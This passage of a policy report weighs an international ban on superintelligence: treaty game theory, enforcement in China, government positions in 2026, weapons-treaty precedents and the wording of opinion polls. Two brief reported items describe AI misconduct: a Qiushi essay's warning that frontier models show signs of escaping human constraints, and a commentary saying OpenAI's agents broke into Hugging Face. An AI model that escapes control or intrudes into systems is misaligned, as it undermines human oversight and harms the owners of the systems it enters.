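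That is a good reason to prefer a treaty to a national ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. But the formula leaves out two possibilities that could still justify a national ban. Two racers may be more dangerous than one, or one country's stopping may make it easier for its rival to stop too, as Geoffrey Irving argues.

It also leaves out inspections, which every serious treaty proposal includes. In the changed version, with a cost of 1, a state that cheats successfully can expect 0.70 instead of 0.50. If getting caught is as bad as losing the race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 29%. But if a state that is caught only has to stop, it loses nothing by trying, so even very good inspectors would not deter it.

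Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The two states choose once, whereas real governments would keep reconsidering as the technology improved. More than two countries might be able to build superintelligence, which would probably make a halt less likely. Governments may disagree about the danger, and leaders also face rivals at home. An American president facing an election might prefer a policy that is popular for two years even if it is bad for the country over 20.

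Governments also act on the harm they expect. The paper argues that they are coming to expect more harm, and cites the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments later set up. These show that officials took the danger more seriously, but neither the declaration nor the institutes limited what anyone could build. The paper's main American example, the 2023 executive order on AI safety, is no longer in force.

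### Whether China could enforce a ban at home

A government may sincerely want to keep a treaty and still fail. One entry in Apart Research's 2025 contest looked at how this could happen in China under *A Narrow Path*.

The plan relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce existing AI rules in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. The entry's author expected trouble to start with regulators doing companies small favours, such as overlooking part of a training run. Over time, a company might get close to superintelligence with its regulator's help.

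Beijing would also depend on local officials to enforce a ban, and they win promotion by bringing in growth and investment. After the government launched a plan in 2013 to reduce air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city that owes its prestige to an AI company might obstruct compute inspections in similar ways.

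Companies could evade the rules too, for instance by keeping each piece of a project below the licensing threshold or buying chips through unofficial channels. Under *A Narrow Path*, firms would help police themselves, but Chinese firms' internal oversight is probably too weak for this, according to the contest entry. It cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data.

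China may have less reason to comply with a ban as it learns to make its own advanced chips. As long as it needs foreign chips, other countries can threaten to withhold them. American policy may already be weakening that threat. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in November the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in other countries. A country that already can't get the chips has little to lose by refusing to sign, and a stronger reason to build its own chip factories.

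The contest entry proposed several remedies:

- **Competence instead of independence:** China's nuclear power regulators work under Party-led ministries but also with international inspectors, and by most accounts the system works well.
- **Central inspections:** Teams from Beijing or abroad could bypass local officials. A treaty could present some of this monitoring as training and technical support, to avoid embarrassing anyone.
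- **Party committees:** Many Chinese companies already have Party officials inside them, who could watch for violations.
- **Rewards from the start:** Members could get advanced chips with built-in controls, senior roles in the joint laboratory and a share of the wealth from safe AI.

The first three would help a Chinese government that wanted to comply but would do little to restrain one that had decided to cheat. Tighter Party control over companies might even make a secret national project easier to organise. Only the rewards address the danger of deliberate cheating. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would rely less on Chinese regulators, because American inspectors would work inside Chinese data centres.

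The United States has similar problems, since a new president can replace officials and revoke orders. According to the entry, the American government and AI companies might currently be the bigger obstacle to international rules.

### What governments said in 2026

Chinese official writing now describes the danger much as supporters of a ban do. In November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

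The remedies are much milder. 青原 wants safety red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for industry to experiment and for each country to choose its own rules. International cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects might build trust, but they would not slow AI training.

A July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), was more direct. It described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and concluded that the answer was to govern AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. China's planned AI law seems to follow the same approach. The news site ifeng reported in November that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of a system.

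Britain has gone further than China in singling out recursive self-improvement. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called it "a dangerous tipping point" and asked other countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027:

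1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

If countries made the first aim binding, it could amount to a ban on any superintelligence that nobody knew how to control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Given that evidence, a developer could hardly promise to meet the first aim. But the announcement doesn't specify what would happen to a developer who couldn't, and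 it sets no limit on training.

President Trump's position is close to the first table in this section, with a large prize and a small danger. His remark to the UN about winning superintelligence implies a large prize. In mid-September he said that critics of rapid development were bringing up "things that won't happen", which implies a small danger, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Two weeks later he refused to put "brakes" on AI or combine efforts with China, "because we're leading by a lot", as ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state with a big lead has more reason to slow down, because it can halt and still probably win. Under a real ban the lead would be worth much less, so Trump's reluctance makes more sense than the model suggests.

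Trump has still agreed to discuss AI safety with China. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments decided to set up a channel for these talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said he would not allow regulation to stifle it, IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave one detail of the agreement, which is that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

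That promise would not stop either country from training a superintelligence, but it resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest, in which the two governments make limited promises before trying a binding agreement. If the situation is closer to "Trust" than to a prisoner's dilemma, even modest talks are useful, because each side needs evidence that the other would also stop.

Trump has made any future ban harder to word. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. Under this usage, a treaty against superintelligence could sound like a treaty against all AI.

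### Nuclear and biological weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an encouraging precedent. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty also shows how inspectors can track a scarce material needed for a weapon, and Aguirre and Miotti both model their proposed agencies on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

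But the treaty lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. Under a superintelligence ban, the most advanced countries would have to give up the same thing as everyone else. The inspections have also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and its full extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If supporters of a ban are right, a single violation of it could be far worse than North Korea's bomb, because the world might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence.

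Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI than with nuclear weapons, because the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, while a bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago. But losing control of a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it, whereas a bomb mainly endangers other countries, so leaders who believe in the danger would have a selfish reason to comply with a ban.

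The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, is closer to what campaigners want. It bans all members, including the great powers, from developing or possessing biological weapons. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for germs that were hard to control, and because they already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. In the model's terms, the United States lost little by stopping alone because the winner's advantage was small, but few governments expect the advantage from advanced AI to be small.

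The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, and it still has none because negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

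## What polls show about public support, and how wording changes the answer

Elected governments are more likely to adopt and keep a ban if voters want one. Polls in the United States regularly find that most people think AI is developing too fast, but results on a ban vary far more. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Only 21% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

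### The main polls

In 2023, pollsters mostly asked about the six-month pause. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about it five days after the pause letter came out, and a few days later tested three versions of the question on a smaller sample. Rethink Priorities, a research group, added a neutral answer option. The Sentience Institute asked about an outright ban in AIMS, its survey of American opinion on AI. It also reports an early AI Policy Institute poll on slowing down AI.

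Pollsters later asked about superintelligence more often. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a poll from the weeks before the institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about Sanders and Casar's bill in September 2026, after the two announced it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey from the same month by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

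Other September polls, including CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of another by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press.

| Pollster or sponsor | Date | American sample | Question | Result |
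|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | The same pause, in three wordings | 57% to 61% support, 19% to 22% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | A similar pause, with a neutral answer | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
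| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Adults | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | 2023 | Adults, nationally representative | Support a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September – 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
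| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Choose a temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the bill's temporary pause and permanent ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Adults | What should happen to the pace of AI | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
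| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Adults | Which of four options for AI companies is closest to your view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

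### YouGov's test of three wordings

YouGov's first question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, and quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this encouraged people to support a pause. In its second poll, YouGov therefore randomly divided its respondents among three versions:

- **No background:** 57% supported a pause. Rethink Priorities gives this figure as 58%.
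- **The letter only:** 61% supported it.
- **The letter and its critics:** 60% supported it after also reading that the letter might threaten research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the test was too small to establish this. When a pollster compares two random groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

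1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares supporting the pause in each group, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between 57% and 61% is 7.5 points. The results are therefore consistent with mentioning the letter having any effect from a three-point drop in support to an 11-point rise.

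The real margin of error is probably wider, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of 4.2 points for its 2026 survey, where the simple formula gives 3.1. Even without this weighting, YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference.

The gap between YouGov's two polls is larger than any gap between its three wordings. Support was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, on the same question. The simple margin of error on that difference is about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The first poll came right after the letter, while the letter was in the news. The second covered only citizens, who answered questions about nuclear war, pandemics and other causes of human extinction before the question about the pause.

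The results of even a much larger test about a pause might not apply to a ban. A six-month pause requires little sacrifice and ends automatically, so people can support it without thinking much about the details. A ban on superintelligence could last for decades. Someone's answer might depend on what they think superintelligence is, what they would give up, and what would end the ban, so arguments and definitions could affect support for a ban more than support for a pause.

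### What the 64% includes

In its summary, the Future of Life Institute reaches 64% by adding people who think nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable to people who think nobody should ever develop it. Adding them is reasonable for measuring opposition to allowing superintelligence today, since both groups would oppose it. But the first group wants something like the 2025 statement, and only the second clearly wants a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

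The summary gives separate figures only for "expert-level" AI, the step below superhuman AI: 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. If the 64% for superhuman AI split in the same proportions, about 19% of adults would want a permanent ban on it and 45% a conditional one. The actual share choosing "never" may be higher, because superhuman AI is more alarming.

Campaigners have also used the poll to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. They count everyone except the 5% who wanted developers to build it "as quickly as possible". The 95% includes the 64% who chose a halt and another 31% who chose neither a halt nor top speed. Someone who wants superintelligence within ten years, with careful testing, would be counted as opposed to a race, as would someone with no opinion.

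In the same poll, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, because the figures add up to 137%. An official choosing between a licensing law and a ban would need to know whether these people wanted a pause followed by slow development or approved of anything that sounded cautious.

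### What else people could choose

One option in the Quinnipiac poll was very similar to the "immediate pause" in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Only 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 64% supported the institute's pause. Quinnipiac's condition was, if anything, easier to meet, because it required AI's safety to be evaluated rather than proven. The main difference is probably that Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow down, and 47% did. Many of them might have supported a halt if that had been the only option they were asked about.

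The AI Policy Institute shows the effect of the alternative most clearly, because it asked about three policies two at a time in a single survey:

| Choice | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

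Support for the ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was standards. A voter can consistently give both answers if she prefers standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Opinion on local data centres followed the same pattern, with 57% wanting a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules and 38% when the alternative was one with safeguards.

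The 21% is still a poor measure of support for banning superintelligence. The ban in the question would have covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. The standards option specified that safeguards would stop AI from evading human control. Supporters of a ban object that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, so they would say the survey offered voters a solution that doesn't exist. An equally fair question would add that developers might not be able to meet the standards.

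The Data for Progress poll had the opposite problem, because it combined the bill's two main policies in one question. Someone who liked the pause but thought a permanent ban went too far had to support or oppose both. The 68% therefore measures support for the package, and support for the permanent ban alone could be well below that. The package had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

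### Agreeing with both sides

The AI Policy Institute's 82% comes from a question that asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In the AIMS survey, for example, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, and 37% opposed the same regulation when asked about opposition, which adds up to more than 100%.

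If everyone had answered consistently, at most 29% could have been opposed. At least eight points of the total must therefore come from how people responded to the two versions. An effect of that size would still leave the 82% a majority, but it is a good reason not to compare that figure directly with results from forced-choice questions.

The available answers matter too. Rethink Priorities offered a neutral option, described the signatories as "some" technology leaders, and briefly gave the other side's view. It found 51% support for a pause and 25% opposition, compared with 60% and 20% in YouGov's version with the critics' argument. The neutral option explains only part of the difference. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 24% were neutral or didn't know, which is only four points higher than the 20% who took neither side in YouGov's, while support was nine points lower. The rest may be due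 to the description of the signatories or to differences between the two samples.

Polls on the pace of AI disagree less than their headlines suggest, once "not sure" answers are taken into account. In a March poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% said AI was moving too fast and 15% were not sure. Leaving out the unsure raises the 57% to 67%, close to AP-NORC's 64%.

### Definitions and arguments

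A poll's definition of AI can change what people imagine before they answer. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. In a Rethink Priorities poll a few months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description made people picture a hostile, independent machine. The later poll also offered more answers between the extremes, which probably accounts for some of the gap, since nearly half of Monmouth's respondents had expected equal amounts of good and harm.

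Bryson Gillette told respondents that superintelligence would outdo people at almost any task, and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples. The persuasion example suggests a machine that manipulates people. Replacing it with medical diagnosis would be just as accurate, and might produce less than 58% opposition. In AIMS, respondents interpreted AGI for themselves, and 63% supported a ban. The two results are close, but the polls were three years apart, and one measured opposition to companies while the other measured support for a law, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of definitions.

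The evidence on how arguments affect answers is a little better. In addition to YouGov's small test, the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll asked about slowing AI down in two versions, one more detailed than the other. In both, 72% wanted to slow down. The share who wanted to speed up was 8% in the shorter version and 15% in the longer one, so the extra detail seems to have led some undecided people to choose speeding up without changing the minds of those who wanted to slow down.

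A University of Maryland survey asked about a different ban, a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Respondents read arguments for and against the treaty. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could help enemies who kept building the weapons, while 74% to 81% found the supporting arguments convincing. After reading the arguments, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty, with an international agency to enforce it.

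That result is encouraging for supporters of a superintelligence treaty, because it shows that a ban can keep broad support after people consider serious objections. But people had less to give up in that case, because autonomous weapons, unlike superintelligence, aren't expected to cure diseases. A similar survey on superintelligence would need to include Nick Bostrom's argument that people could die because of a delay.

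### Mentioning China

Pollsters often present competition with China as the alternative to caution. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured a careful, controlled approach over racing ahead.

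AP-NORC instead asked people how important competition with China is as a goal of American AI policy. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that slightly under half called it extremely or very important. Many Americans evidently want to stay ahead of China, but not enough to choose speed over caution.

The word "careful" also invites agreement, since few people would ask for carelessness. A question about a ban should describe the possible downsides of restraint. It could say that the United States would stop while China continued, as might happen under the Sanders-Casar bill, or that both countries would stop and inspect each other, as under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Someone could easily oppose the first and support the second.

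### How firmly people hold these opinions

Many people answer questions about superintelligence without having thought about it before. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that such polls might record "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. That year, almost half of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Yet Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 4% considered it the most likely cause of human extinction.

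Naming a specific danger can increase concern. In its second 2023 poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about particular causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov's explanation was that a specific example makes an outcome seem more plausible. A poll that describes a superintelligence escaping human control before asking about a ban could have the same effect.

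People's forecasts are also inconsistent across polls. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. But when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how AI would compare with professionals in ten years, only 28% expected it to be better at scientific research, and 14% expected it to be better at running a business. The polls used different samples, but superhuman AI would have to be better at both tasks, so many people who say they expect it may have something much weaker in mind.

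In the same survey, YouGov asked about a proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% were in favour, 40% against and 30% not sure. Two months later, the AI Policy Institute described three ways to divide power between Congress and the states, and only 16% wanted to bar state laws entirely. Half wanted states to act until Congress did, a compromise that YouGov hadn't offered. On a technical question, support can fall by half when a poll offers other options.

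AI also matters less to voters than most of these results suggest. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. A politician who ignored the 68% support for the Sanders-Casar bill might lose few votes over it. But 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents predicted that AI would become a more important political issue.

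Even so, the public's general preference for caution has been fairly consistent over time. Zhang (2019) found mixed support for developing machines that match people at most work, years before ChatGPT, and the public already expected more harm than good from them. In 2023, 49% of AIMS respondents said AI was developing too fast and 19% were unsure, so about 60% of those with a view thought it was too fast. The AP-NORC figure three years later was only slightly higher. Opinions about particular policies change the most.

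Support for a ban may also depend on who would run it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS data and found that people who trusted the government more, or saw greater risks in AI, were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support either. More recently, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Distrust of companies makes a ban more attractive, but people who distrust the government also doubt those who would enforce it.

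### Who paid for the poll

Some poll sponsors want a particular result, and they choose the questions, the alternatives offered and which figure to put in the headline. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition. The poll in which AI ranked last was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed.

Sponsorship doesn't always push results in the expected direction. Half the voters in the poll for Bores's group said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in a poll by AP-NORC, which has no such stake. Reading a poll's question is more useful than dismissing the poll because of its sponsor, since independent pollsters also ask questions that favour one side. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development isn't much of a drawback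 to people who already think AI is moving too fast.

How a pollster finds people can matter as well. AP-NORC selects its panel at random from American households. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use people who volunteer for online surveys, then adjust the sample to resemble the population. The margin of error doesn't cover the possibility that volunteers think differently from everyone else. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of people over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35, while AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two surveys asked different questions, so recruitment may not explain the difference, but campaigners should be careful about claiming that either the old or the young are on their side.

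### Outside the United States

A worldwide ban would need support in other countries, where there is less evidence on this question. The share of Europeans who "totally" agreed that AI needs careful management rose from 53% in a 2017 European Union poll to 68% in a 2023 survey by GovAI, a research centre. In Britain, YouGov found that the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose 10 points in 2023. Yet only 17% of Britons thought first of its apocalyptic potential when AI came up, and far more thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

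These results suggest that European voters would accept strict rules. They don't show support for a ban, since nearly everyone, including people who want to build superintelligence, can agree that a powerful technology needs careful management. In the same British research, 68% had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI. Polls would be a poor guide to China's position, because its leaders don't have to win competitive elections.

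### An experiment that would settle it

A single large survey could show how much wording matters for a ban on superintelligence. Each respondent would answer one main question, and a computer would randomly choose between two versions of each of its five parts:

| Part of the question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| How long the ban lasts | Permanently | Until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe |
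| Definition | The word "superintelligence" only | The 2025 statement's definition |
| Arguments | None | The best argument from each side |
| Other countries | No mention | China may continue |
| Answers offered | Support or oppose the ban | Choose the ban, mandatory standards or no new rules |

This gives 32 questions. With 10,000 respondents, only about 310 people would answer each one, but 5,000 would see each version of each part. The simple margin of error on the effect of any one part would be about two points, compared with 7.5 in YouGov's test. The survey could also show whether the effect of one part depends on another, such as whether mentioning China reduces support for a permanent ban more than for a conditional one. The simple margin of error on that comparison would be about four points. YouGov's first poll had twice as many respondents, so a survey of this size is practical.

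Two groups that disagree, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, should write the arguments together and publish their predictions before anyone sees the results. That would prevent either group from choosing a convenient question afterwards. The pollster should recruit people at random and put the main question first, so that questions about extinction or cancer cures cannot influence the answers to it.

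A month later, the pollster should ask the same people the same version again. If many switched sides, their first answers were probably pseudo-opinions. If most gave the same answer, and a majority chose the ban even when offered standards as an alternative and told that China might continue, lawmakers would have much better evidence of a public mandate than any single percentage in today's polls.
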